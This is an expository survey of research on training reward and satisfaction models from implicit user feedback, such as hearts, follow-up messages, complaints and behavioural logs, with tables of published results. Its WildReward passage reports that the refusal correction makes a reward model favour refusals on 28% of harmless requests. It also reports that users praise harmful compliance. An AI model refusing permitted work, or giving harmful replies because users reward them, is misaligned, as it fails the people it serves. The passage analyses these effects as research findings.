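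The same thing can happen with hearts. If a new version draws people into friendly chat, where hearts are common, its heart rate will rise even if its answers to the 10,000 fixed prompts are no better. Li shows that the two methods are sure to agree when the gap between the models on shared prompts is large enough compared with the shift in what users ask, but they may disagree when the gap is smaller.

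### A larger audit at Meta

A later study from Meta shows how a good record on past versions can mislead. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts with live results for 489 pairs of assistant versions from 27 A/B tests. Like P[Love], their classifier is a language model with a binary head trained on cross-entropy, but it predicts whether the user will start a new session within six hours. They averaged its scores over a fixed set of 4,832 conversations and counted a forecast as definite only if its 95% interval excluded zero.

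The raw score failed badly when one of the two versions ran on a more capable class of model than the other.

| Experiments | Definite forecasts across tiers | Right | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 64 | 57 | 6 |
| First later batch | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Second later batch | 32 | 1 | 31 |

A developer who had looked only at the earlier experiments would have trusted this score, which was wrong in 53 of the next 54 comparisons. The new versions differed from their controls by more than almost any earlier pair had. The score had already failed on the few earlier pairs with comparably large differences. Of its seven definite forecasts for those pairs, six pointed the wrong way and none was right, but there were too few of these cases to have much effect on the overall result.

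Li and colleagues combined the raw score with three other features, including the tier, and fixed the formula before either later batch ran. The combined forecast made no wrong-direction errors in those batches. In the first, the corrected direction was due entirely to the tier term, not the classifier.

For versions from the same tier, the raw score was much safer. In the second later batch, it made 40 definite forecasts. The A/B test confirmed 23 of them and found no clear effect in the other 17, so none pointed the wrong way. The combined forecast was only slightly better, and the difference could be chance. Developers mostly need comparisons within a tier when they choose between training checkpoints or system prompts.

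Returning within six hours is a different label from a heart, and probably harder to predict from a single reply, so these failures don't show that P[Love] would fail in the same way. They are still relevant to how Han and colleagues propose to use it, which is to predict whether "an arbitrary new LLM" will improve or worsen the user's experience, as measured by hearts, based on a strong correlation over past versions. Ten past versions can't support a claim that broad, though they can support using P[Love] to compare versions similar to those ten, alongside the separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety that the team also recommends.

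### Learning from replies without a rival

The log contains only the reply the user received, so it is hard to tell how much that reply contributed to a heart. If a user writes "Thank you, you've really helped me today", almost any polite answer might get a heart. A model can reduce its loss by learning that grateful prompts lead to hearts, but this doesn't help it choose between two replies to the same prompt.

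Developers usually avoid this problem by training reward models on pairs. An annotator sees two replies to one prompt and picks the better one, and the model learns to score the preferred reply, *r*⁺, above the rejected one, *r*⁻. The standard loss for a pair, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

L = −log σ(*s*(*c*, *r*⁺) − *s*(*c*, *r*⁻))

where *s* is the score, *c* is the context and σ is the same function that turned *z* into a probability. Suppose each score is the sum of one part that depends only on the context and another that depends on the reply. The first part is identical for both replies and disappears in the subtraction, so the model gains nothing by learning which prompts make people happy. With single labelled replies there is no subtraction. The same is true of *WildReward* (2026), a reward model that learns from users' next messages instead of button presses.

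Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained on single replies instead of pairs. They took a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies, and trained one model on the full pairs. For a second model, they discarded one reply from each pair at random and labelled the remaining one 1 if it had been preferred and 0 if not. They then tested how well both models picked the better reply in new pairs. The model trained on single replies was only about 3% less accurate, and the gap narrowed as the data grew, becoming marginal above 100,000 examples.

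This result is encouraging, but real hearts are harder to learn from. Because the team discarded replies at random, every prompt was equally likely to end up with a 1 or a 0, regardless of its content. In Meta's logs, a grateful prompt is much more likely to come with a heart than a question about tax forms. The labels in the experiment also came from people who had compared both replies, and none were missing. The 3% therefore reflects the effect of losing pairs under ideal conditions and excludes the effect of confusing a good reply with a happy user.

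### Pairs from Reddit

Real feedback can also be used to compare pairs of replies when many people answer the same message. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, used Reddit, where a comment may have dozens of replies, each with its own votes. Their model, DialogRPT, predicts how many direct answers a reply gets, how long the conversation after it lasts, and its upvotes minus its downvotes.

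Raw vote counts would have been misleading because a dull comment in a popular forum can collect more votes than a clever one in a quiet forum, and early replies get more attention than late ones. The team therefore compared two replies only if they answered the same comment and appeared within an hour of each other. The better-received reply also had to lead by a minimum margin and could not have more downvotes than upvotes. Of the 133 million pairs collected, about 88 million compared two human replies, and the rest compared human replies with random or machine-written ones. The training loss was the Bradley–Terry loss in a different notation.

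On pairs from the following year, DialogRPT picked the reply with more direct answers 75% of the time and the one with the better vote score 68% of the time. Choosing by length alone gave 60% and 53%. For replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), DialogRPT gave a vote score of 0.17 to "Me too!" and 0.61 to an offer of a free textbook.

The pairing rules do not remove every confounder. A reply posted 50 minutes before its rival still has a head start, and people may upvote a comment because others already have. Reddit users also reward different things than Meta users do with hearts. Words such as "thanks", "nice" and "awesome" were typical of comments that drew few answers on Reddit, whereas P[Love] gives its highest scores to warm and encouraging messages. A model trained on one of these signals would be a poor substitute for one trained on the other, although both predict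 a form of approval.

DialogRPT did worse on machine-written replies. When Gao and colleagues asked people which of two such replies they would rather send or receive, a combination of the three feedback predictors agreed with them only 63% of the time. Agreement rose to 79% when the team added a model that predicted whether a reply sounded human. The feedback predictors were trained only on comments written by people, so their training never required them to penalize the kinds of mistakes machines make.

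### Many votes on the same reply

Some assistants send the same reply to many people, which lets developers predict a share of likes instead of a single press. *Overview of the NLPCC 2023 Shared Task 9* (Teng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest at a Chinese language processing conference that used such data from Xiaomi's voice assistant, XiaoAi. The data covered 20,000 user queries with about three replies each. In the training set, the average reply had 16 likes and 8 dislikes. Contestants had to predict each reply's likes as a share of its total likes and dislikes.

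This setup avoids two of the problems with hearts. Users have to press a button to register a dislike, so silence doesn't count as disapproval, and different replies to the same query can be compared directly. But the organisers kept only queries with enough feedback, which favours common requests with stock answers, and the share of likes still leaves out everyone who didn't press a button.

The eight teams that entered scored between 90.72 and 92.13 out of 100, according to the conference proceedings, *Natural Language Processing and Chinese Computing* (2023). The scoring formula gives high scores even to inaccurate predictions. Each reply's score is 100 ÷ (1 + KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted share is from the true one. For a reply with a true share of 65%, a prediction of 45% would earn 92.5. A system could therefore have won the contest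 while missing by 20 percentage points on typical replies. The overview also gives no score for always predicting the average share, so it is unclear how much the teams' models learned from the text.

The winning entry, *Adversarial Training and Model Ensemble* (Wang, Leng and colleagues, 2023), combined five Chinese language models and trained them on slightly perturbed inputs to make them more robust. The combination scored 91.8 on the validation data, while the individual models scored between 91.2 and 91.4 with ordinary training. Such a small gain from the added complexity may mean that the remaining errors have more to do with what the text leaves out, such as who was asking and why, than with how well the models process it.

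## Training on what users say next

Few replies get a heart, but users answer every reply except the last one in a conversation. Developers can use these answers to train a feedback model in two steps. First, a language model reads the assistant's reply together with the user's next message and labels the user's reaction to the reply. Then the developer trains the feedback model to predict that label from the context and the reply alone, so that it can also score replies that no user has answered.

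If Dana answers the critical reply with "You haven't even looked at my numbers", the labeller marks the reply as rejected, and the feedback model learns to give lower scores to similar replies to similar questions.

Errors can enter at each step. Dana may be annoyed by a reply that helps her, the labeller may misread her message, and the feedback model may learn the wrong pattern from a correct label. As with Alexa's annotators, testing the model on more labels from the same source can't show whether the labels are right.

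### The self-feeding chatbot

In 2019, Hancock and colleagues still needed people to provide the first labels for their "self-feeding" chatbot. Crowdworkers chatted with the bot and rated each of its replies from 1 to 5. The team counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3, 4 or 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to make the two groups more distinct. They then trained a classifier to recognise dissatisfaction from the conversation, including what the user said next.

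With only 1,000 training examples, the classifier found 84% of the replies that had displeased users, and 84% of the replies it flagged were real failures. Searching for typical phrases, such as variants of "what are you talking about?", found only 27% of the failures. Flagging replies when the bot's uncertainty about what to say was high worked no better than flagging every reply.

After deployment, the bot used the classifier to collect its own training data. If estimated satisfaction was above 0.5, the bot stored the user's message as an example of good conversation to imitate. Otherwise, it asked the user for a correction and learned to predict it. The team tested the bot by having it pick a person's actual next line from 20 candidates. A bot trained on 20,000 lines of human conversation was right 30.3% of the time, and adding 60,000 stored messages and 60,000 corrections raised this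 to 39.7%. For a bot that started with 131,000 lines, the gain was much smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%.

The classifier was much better at finding bad replies than good ones. When the team trained the bot on its own replies that had scored above 0.5, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. They also trained a classifier to find replies that would earn a 5, but at least 30% of its picks were wrong, even with 34,000 training examples. Hancock and colleagues explain that unhappy users tend to say one of a few things, while a conversation that is going very well looks like an ordinary one.

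### Feedback without a rating

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for unprompted feedback from users instead of using ratings. They read 300 conversations of more than one exchange from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. After removing offensive and non-English conversations, they had 223 left. About a third of these (77) contained feedback, with 101 pieces in total.

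| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error only | "You're wrong" | 13 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you" | 9 |

This kind of feedback may be becoming more common. A sample of 100 conversations with the self-feeding chatbot contained only 11 cases, although the bot made many mistakes. The team suspects that people expect more from newer models and talk to them more naturally.

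Finding the feedback automatically was difficult. A language model, Mixtral, marked 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 of them matched the 101 that the human annotator had found, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Some of the mismatches are debatable. One user said they were interested in how the model worked, got a general answer, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled the question as feedback that the answer had left something out, while the annotator considered it a new request. The list of categories helped a great deal. Without the list, when the team asked Mixtral only to find signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, it returned 693 passages, and none matched the annotator's.

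The method produced 173,859 examples from the full collection, with about 15 negative examples for each positive one. If precision was again 43%, an annotator would accept only about 75,000 of them.

The team then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 8,400 replies that had drawn positive feedback. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the fine-tuned model beat the original 78% of the time. Fine-tuning on the same number of random chats gave 75%, so most of the gain came from fine-tuning on chats of any kind. Adding replies that had drawn negative feedback raised the figure to 79%.

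### How WildReward gets its labels

*WildReward* uses the full two-step method. Its data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between OpenAI's GPT models and people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled the follow-up messages. In a first sample of 10,000, it classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers read 200 of the classified messages and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the reply. The other neutral messages were related questions, which might show interest.

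For the main dataset, the labeller chose from five labels. The researchers dropped the neutral messages and numbered the other labels from 1 to 4.

| Label | Typical message | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." | Dropped |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
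| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The researchers wanted the labeller, gpt-oss-120b, to choose "neutral" unless it had strong evidence for another label. But their prompt also let it judge the reply itself when the user's message was unclear. Even if the user only said "Okay, next question", it could label an excellent reply as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection.

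The researchers next looked for positive reactions hidden among the neutral messages. They reasoned that if a user praises one reply, nearby replies on the same topic are probably good too. They relabelled a neutral case as positive if the user's request closely resembled one with positive feedback no more than two turns away. They measured resemblance by converting each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and required a cosine similarity above 0.6. This recovered about 12,310 positives, an increase of 29%. In a check of 20 cases, 90% supported the reasoning, but with so few cases the true error rate could be as high as 30%.

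The finished dataset has 186,000 examples. The 29% increase implies that about 55,000 of them, or three in ten, are positive. In the first sample, only one in 18 of the messages that expressed a verdict was positive. The recovered cases explain little of this difference. The prompt for the first sample already counted interested follow-up questions as positive, so a likelier cause is the rule that let the labeller rely on its own judgement. If so, many of the positive labels reflect a language model's assessment of the reply rather than the user's.

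### Why 572 labels mattered

Users sometimes complain when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the labeller then marks the refusal as a bad reply. To fix this, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b review the negative labels and check whether the assistant had refused and whether the request was harmful. This corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset.

They then trained their smaller feedback model, with four billion parameters, both with and without this correction, and tested the two versions on pairs of replies from RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. The right choice was the refusal if the request was harmful and the helpful answer if it was harmless.

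| Training labels | Right choice, harmful requests | Right choice, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| With the refusal check | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without it | 28.5% | 97.0% |

So few labels could have such a large effect because refusals are rare. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that refusals make up less than 1% of replies in WildChat. If the same holds for WildReward's training data, it contains fewer than 1,860 refusals, and the 572 make up at least 30% of them. Refusals also tend to use the same few phrases. Without the correction, a model can easily learn that any reply starting with "I'm sorry, but I can't" is bad, and its training data contains few counterexamples.

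That rule works well for harmless requests, which is why accuracy on them was so high without the check. With the check, the model chose the wrong reply for 28% of harmless requests instead of 3%. The check is still worth having because it raises average accuracy over the two groups from 63% to 81%, but it makes the model favor refusals too much. The exact figures are also unstable, since leaving out the recovered positives, which have little to do with safety, cut accuracy on harmful requests from 90.4% to 68.3%.

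Correcting these labels changes what the model predicts. A user who complains about a refusal is displeased, and a model trained on the original labels would probably predict that reaction better. A model trained on the corrected labels predicts something closer to whether the reply was appropriate. That is preferable in a reward model, but a developer who wants to estimate how many users are happy needs the original labels.

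WildReward's check also covers only negative labels, so it can't catch praise for a harmful reply. Liu and colleagues found that users often praise a model for complying with an improper request, and that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. If a user gets instructions for something dangerous and writes "Perfect answer", the reply enters the training data at level 4.

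### From four levels to one score

The four levels have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. Positive engagement is better than error correction, but nobody can say by how much. WildReward therefore uses ordinal regression, a method that relies only on the order. For each reply, the model estimates three probabilities: that the user's reaction, *y*, is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The loss is

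L = −Σ [1(*y* > *k*) log P(*y* > *k*) + 1(*y* ≤ *k*) log(1 − P(*y* > *k*))], summed over *k* = 1, 2, 3

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is the same cross-entropy loss that Han and colleagues used for hearts, applied to three yes-or-no questions at once. The score is

R = 1 + P(*y* > 1) + P(*y* > 2) + P(*y* > 3)

Suppose the three probabilities for a reply are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 2.7. The probabilities also imply a 10% chance of rejection, 20% of a correction, 60% of positive engagement and 10% of explicit satisfaction, and the average level weighted by these chances is also 2.7. The loss is 0.57 if the user then engages positively and 3.61 if the user rejects the reply. After a rejection, training pushes all three probabilities down.

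A single score can hide disagreement between users. A reply that half of users would correct and half would engage with scores 2.5, and so does one that half would reject and half would thank the assistant for. The critical reply to Dana might well divide users in the second way. Averaging also assumes equal distances between the categories, which the loss does not. And because the training data leave out neutral messages, the score predicts only how users will react if they express a verdict, and most don't.

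### How good the scores are

The researchers compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models, which were trained on pairs of replies that annotators or other models had ranked. The table compares the larger WildReward model, which has eight billion parameters, with the best conventional model on each test.

| Test | WildReward-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
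| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward won two of the seven comparisons. Its clearest win was on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse reply has the more attractive style. One conventional model with 70 billion parameters fell from 92.2% on the easy part to 47.8% on the hard part, which is worse than guessing. WildReward fell only from 83.5% to 69.7%. The researchers think its accuracy fell less because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. The labeller's own judgement of quality and the newer language model on which WildReward was built may also have contributed.

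WildReward did less well at predicting human preference, although it learned from human reactions. This isn't necessarily a failure. People who compare two replies side by side may not value the same things as users trying to get something done, so the benchmark results are weak evidence of how well WildReward predicts the reactions of users like those it learned from.

In a separate test that comes closer to that question, the researchers measured AUROC on 948 new WildChat replies that had received a positive or negative reaction. WildReward clearly beat the conventional models. However, the researchers labelled the replies with much the same method as the training data, left out neutral reactions, and removed complaints that seemed to be about personal taste. Because the replies came from different conversations, WildReward could have done well partly by recognising which requests leave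 people satisfied. Conventional models don't learn this because they are trained on pairs of replies to the same request.

The model was well calibrated when choosing between two replies. The researchers used half of the normal RM-Bench pairs to convert the difference between two scores into a confidence that the higher-scoring reply was better. On the other half, confidence and accuracy differed by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, a conventional model. A developer could use this confidence to send uncertain cases to a person. About half the pairs had scores that differed by more than 0.2, and accuracy on those was 87%. These results cover only comparisons, so they don't show that a reply with a score of 2.7 will get reactions that average 2.7.

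A model trained on feedback from ten times as many users was consistently more accurate than one trained on the same amount of feedback from fewer users. A plausible reason is that some people thank the assistant for everything and others are always curt, so a model trained on few users may learn their habits instead of what makes a reply good.

The researchers also used WildReward to train an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The assistant wrote eight replies to each of about 20,000 prompts, and training made it more likely to write replies like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write replies like the lowest. Its average over six benchmarks, in which no users took part, rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM chose the replies. The largest gains were on the two benchmarks where another language model judged the replies. When the assistant wrote all the replies before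 training began, the average rose only to 58.6.

### When learning from complaints backfires

Liu and colleagues had less success with the same kind of data. They began by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, using the five categories from 2024 and a sixth for no feedback. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, almost all of it negative. WildReward's labeller classed only 18% of WildChat messages as feedback, mainly because it defined feedback more narrowly and counted many follow-up questions as neutral.

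The annotators agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.74 for positive, negative or none), but GPT-4o-mini matched their labels for only 55% of messages. Liu and colleagues still found the feedback informative about users. For example, refusals were about as common before complaints as before other messages, so most complaints were about something other than refusals.

They then tested whether the content of a complaint could help produce a better reply. For each of 1,000 replies that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote one new reply from the original request alone and another from the request and the complaint. A reward model compared the two. When it was given the complaint, it preferred the reply informed by the complaint in only 48% of cases for LMSYS and 44% for WildChat. When it was given only the original request, the figures were 19% and 9%.

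Finally, they used the new replies to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Each training set had 20,000 conversations. The test questions came from MT-Bench, which has short questions written for the purpose, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers. These are the results for training on WildChat:

| New replies used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
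|---|---|---|---|---|
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To the same requests, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved answers to the short questions but made answers to the long ones much worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that requests in WildBench already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained on replies that include details the user only asked for later may learn to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the instructions.

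### Whether the two results conflict

The two results are compatible because the teams used the messages differently. WildReward reduces each message to one of four levels and learns from 186,000 of them which kinds of replies tend to go well. One unfair complaint has little effect, unless it belongs to a rare group such as refusals. Liu and colleagues used the wording of each complaint to write a reply for an assistant to imitate, so an unfair or idiosyncratic complaint directly affected the training target.

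They also ran one experiment closer to WildReward, using KTO, a method that makes praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. Training on WildChat data this way lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 24.3 but raised Mistral's from −19.0 to 11.7. KTO can learn only from the replies in the log, most of which came from older models. A feedback model can score replies that the assistant writes during training, and WildReward's own results suggest that this matters, because replies written in advance brought almost no gain.

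Part of the disagreement may also come from the judges. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good replies, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of just the inactive ones. A small model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 78% of the errors when given simulated feedback describing what was wrong, and 43% without feedback. A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 96% with feedback and 86% without. In the cases that Gemini fixed only with feedback, a stronger model asked to pick the better reply chose the corrected one just 55% of the time.

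With real feedback, the larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable, because the automatic check of whether a reply had resolved the issue agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The judge in this study saw only the original request, so its mistakes could help explain the 19% and 9% that Liu and colleagues found, and perhaps the low WildBench scores. They would not help explain the 48% and 44%, where the reward model could see the complaint.

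Neither side checked its results with the people who had given the feedback. WildReward provides good evidence that training on users' messages can produce a useful model for scoring replies, but much weaker evidence that the model's scores predict what users would say.

### Silence and changes of topic

In most messages, users don't judge the previous reply, and researchers disagree about how to treat these messages. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, counted moving on to the next step as positive. In their experiment, a person described abstract shapes and a model tried to select them. The model then labelled its own past moves based on what the person said next and trained on those labels. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. Moving on is good evidence of success in this game, because players have little reason to describe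 the next shape while the last selection is wrong. It is weaker evidence in chat, where a user who changes the subject may have got what they needed or may have given up.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid the decision by using no labels at all. Their method compares how likely the assistant is to write each word of its reply before and after it sees the user's next message. The training signal for a word is

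log(probability after seeing the message ÷ probability before)

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. If adding the complaint to the assistant's context lowers the probability of the word "water" from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes the word less likely next time. If a user gets a draft email and then asks for the product of 27 and 4, the probabilities of the words in the email hardly change, so the message has almost no effect on training.

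Training on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained user feedback raised one model's score on AlpacaEval, a general test of reply quality, from 49.3 to 51.9. Training on the same number of random conversations raised it to 50.7 but made the model slightly worse at maths and coding. Ignoring changes of topic is therefore fairly safe, but it leaves out every satisfied user who moves on without comment. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that the method can't distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to coax the assistant into unsafe behaviour.

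None of these methods can label a reply if the user writes nothing after it. About two-thirds of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M have only one exchange, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues could not use them in 2024. Longer conversations lose only their final reply, so they have more weight in the training data. A user who needs ten attempts provides nine labels, while one who gets the right answer immediately provides none. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes a statistical correction for such gaps. It sorts examples into four hidden groups to account for some replies being more likely than others to draw a reaction. As with ratings, the correction depends on how accurately it estimates who stays silent.

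### Complaints about an unclear request

A follow-up can look like a complaint when the user is only adding a requirement they hadn't mentioned. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who receives a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 paper, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been an excellent answer to the original request. Don-Yehiya's team had a language model review real negative feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications.

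WildReward removed complaints that reflected personal preference from its 948 test cases but not from its training data. If Dana answers the critical reply with "I forgot to say that I already own the van", the labeller may label this as an error correction, even though the reply made good use of everything she had said.

Labels like this lower the predicted scores for vague requests in general, which does no harm when a developer compares two replies to the same request. But they also train the feedback model to score replies higher when they add details the user didn't ask for. That helps when most people want the same detail, such as a label on an axis, but if only a few want it, as with the vegan recipe, the model will favour replies that are worse for everyone else.

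## Text-only classifiers compared with models that see more

P[Love] and WildReward predict a user's reaction from the text of the conversation. A company's logs usually hold much more, such as how long the user looked at the reply, what they clicked, whether the system reported an error and how they rated earlier replies. A feedback model that uses none of this is a text-only classifier. Studies often find that such a classifier does worse than a model with more inputs, but the baselines they call text-only differ in what they read and when.

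A reply-only classifier reads just the assistant's message. It could detect that one of Dana's two replies is warm and the other blunt, but its input doesn't include her expectation that two in three passers-by will buy a coffee. A dialogue classifier also reads the rest of the conversation, as P[Love] does. A sentiment classifier reads the user's next message and labels its tone as positive, neutral or negative. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) combines scores from a language model with a simple version of this method, which treats words such as "no" and "don't" in a programmer's next message as signs of dissatisfaction and thanks as a sign of satisfaction.

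### Which comparisons are fair

A sentiment classifier runs after the user has reacted, so if it beats a reply-only classifier, the result shows how much information the reaction adds, not which model judges replies better. The same is true of any model that uses clicks or reading time. Dialogue classifiers see the reaction in some studies but not in others, which end the transcript at the reply.

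| Text-only baseline | Can it score an unsent reply? | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reply alone | Yes | Models that add the context or the user's history |
| Dialogue up to the reply | Yes | Models that add the user's history or earlier system data |
| Dialogue including later turns | No | Models that add clicks, reading time or later system data |
| Tone of the next message | No | Models that add clicks, reading time or later system data |

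Differences in training can also make a comparison unfair. If the model with extra inputs was trained on thousands of user ratings and the text-only model is a general language model following a prompt, the first may predict better even if the extra inputs are worthless.

### What the user's response reveals

Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Turing*, measured how much the user's response helps predict satisfaction. They rated caller satisfaction from 1 to 5 for 1,250 exchanges from a telephone bus information service, after reading each exchange and what the caller said next. They then trained simple models based on counts of words and word pairs to predict the rating from different parts of the exchange.

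| Input | Accuracy | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Previous turn | 47.5% | 1.31 |
| System's reply | 55.7% | 1.14 |
| Caller's response | 60.3% | 0.81 |
| Previous turn and reply | 54.6% | 1.08 |
| Reply and response | 65.8% | 0.67 |
| All three | 65.8% | 0.68 |

The user's response was the best single input. It beat the assistant's reply by less than five percentage points in accuracy on about 375 test cases, but its advantage in average error was much clearer. The two worked best together, which makes sense because a user's "yes" means something different after "Did you say Forbes Avenue?" than after "Do you want to start again?"

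The comparison favours models given the caller's response, because the researchers had read that response before they chose the rating. A caller's angry "no" was both an input to the model and a reason for the rating it had to predict. Ratings from the callers themselves might have been harder to predict from the response. Still, seeing the response helped the researchers agree with each other, raising their kappa from a poor 0.21 to 0.52. In a smaller sample from four collections of dialogues, they rated the system higher without the response in 35% of cases and lower in 19%, so they tended to be too generous without it.

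For *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues at Amazon also told annotators to consider the user's follow-up. They trained models on 30,500 Alexa turns, starting with system data such as the speech recogniser's confidence. They then added new inputs, including whether the user rephrased the request and how popular its topic was among all users. For simple requests, the correlation between the models' predictions and annotators' ratings rose from 0.74 to 0.80, and topic popularity contributed most. Popularity depends only on the request, so it can't help a developer choose between replies. On an Alexa skill absent from the training data, the most useful new input was whether Alexa had apologised or said it couldn't help. That input, which comes from the reply's wording, raised the correlation from 0.50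 to 0.67.

### System data and dialogue text at Alexa

Bodigutla's team designed its inputs by hand. A year later, *IQ-Net* (Ling, Yao and colleagues, 2020) gave a neural network the raw text of the user's request, Alexa's answer and the user's next request. The network also received system metadata, such as whether the user had interrupted, how long they waited before speaking again and whether Alexa had understood the request. It predicted whether annotators would call the exchange defective.

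A conventional model that used only the metadata was right 82.5% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that about a third of the exchanges were defective, so a model that never predicted a defect would have been right about 67% of the time. IQ-Net, which also used the text, was right 85.8% of the time. Adding features from the same text to the conventional model raised its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the benefit of text depended on how well the model could use it.

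Every version had the metadata, so these results show only how much text adds to it. Removing any single item of metadata changed IQ-Net's accuracy by less than one point, and removing the label for the user's intent improved it slightly. The next request mattered much less than it had for the bus service. Leaving out its comparison with the first request lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, while leaving out the comparison between the request and the answer lowered it by 2.4. The metadata probably made the next request partly redundant, since an interruption or a quick second attempt already shows that something went wrong.

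### Why behaviour and text can tie

Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães (2023), in *Rating Prediction in Conversational Task Assistants with Behavioral and Conversational-Flow Features*, tested each kind of input separately. Their data came from an assistant in Amazon's TaskBot competition, which guided Alexa users through recipes and home repairs. About 10% of users rated the conversation when it ended. The team trained models on these ratings to predict whether a user would give 4 or 5 stars.

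The best behaviour-based model was right 68.6% of the time, the best text-based model 69.0%, and the combined model 69.6%. With 169 test conversations, the combined model got between one and two more right than the behaviour-based model. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the study can't show which model is best, but all three beat the 54% accuracy of always predicting a high rating.

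The two kinds of input also overlapped. The behavioural data mostly counted events that a reader could find in the transcript, such as repeated requests, completed recipe steps and answers in which the assistant said it could not help. The "text" model also received tags for the user's device, the type of task, the detected intent and the part of the system that wrote each reply. Without those tags, the combined model's accuracy fell to 65.9%, so the 69.0% is not a text-only result.

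The model's mistakes suggest a limit to how well ratings can be predicted from any log. Ferreira and colleagues examined 50 of these mistakes. In 12, the user gave a low rating although the assistant had answered every request correctly, and in seven, the user gave a high rating to a conversation that had made no progress. More detailed behavioural data would probably not have helped the model predict these 19 ratings.

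Among the behavioural signals, a longer delay before the assistant's last response predicted a higher rating, even though people generally dislike waiting. The delay was long when users finished a task and zero when they stopped abruptly, so the model had learned to treat a long delay as a sign of a finished task. A faster server could therefore cause the model to misclassify satisfied users as dissatisfied.

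### How STaRS interprets behaviour

Behaviour should matter more when users have no reason to write back. Some search engines put an AI overview, a generated summary, above their ranked links. Users can read it, scroll past it, click a link or search again, but they seldom respond in words. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents STaRS, a model built to predict how satisfied users are with these overviews.

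The ratings came from two sources. A commercial search engine showed users a pop-up asking them to rate the overview from 1 to 5, which produced 6,589 rated searches from about 5,400 people. In a laboratory study, 31 people carried out search tasks and rated the overview after each query, for a total of 554 queries. The logs recorded how long the overview and the ranked results were on screen, which results the user clicked, how long the user spent on them, and what the user searched for next. Each search had about four such signals.

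STaRS is a language model that receives the query, the overview, a written description of each signal, and the text of any pages the user saw or clicked. It first explains what each signal probably means and marks it as positive, negative or neutral. Then it gives an overall reason and a score from 1 to 5. The prompt tells it not to add up the marks, because one strong sign of failure can outweigh several weak signs of success.

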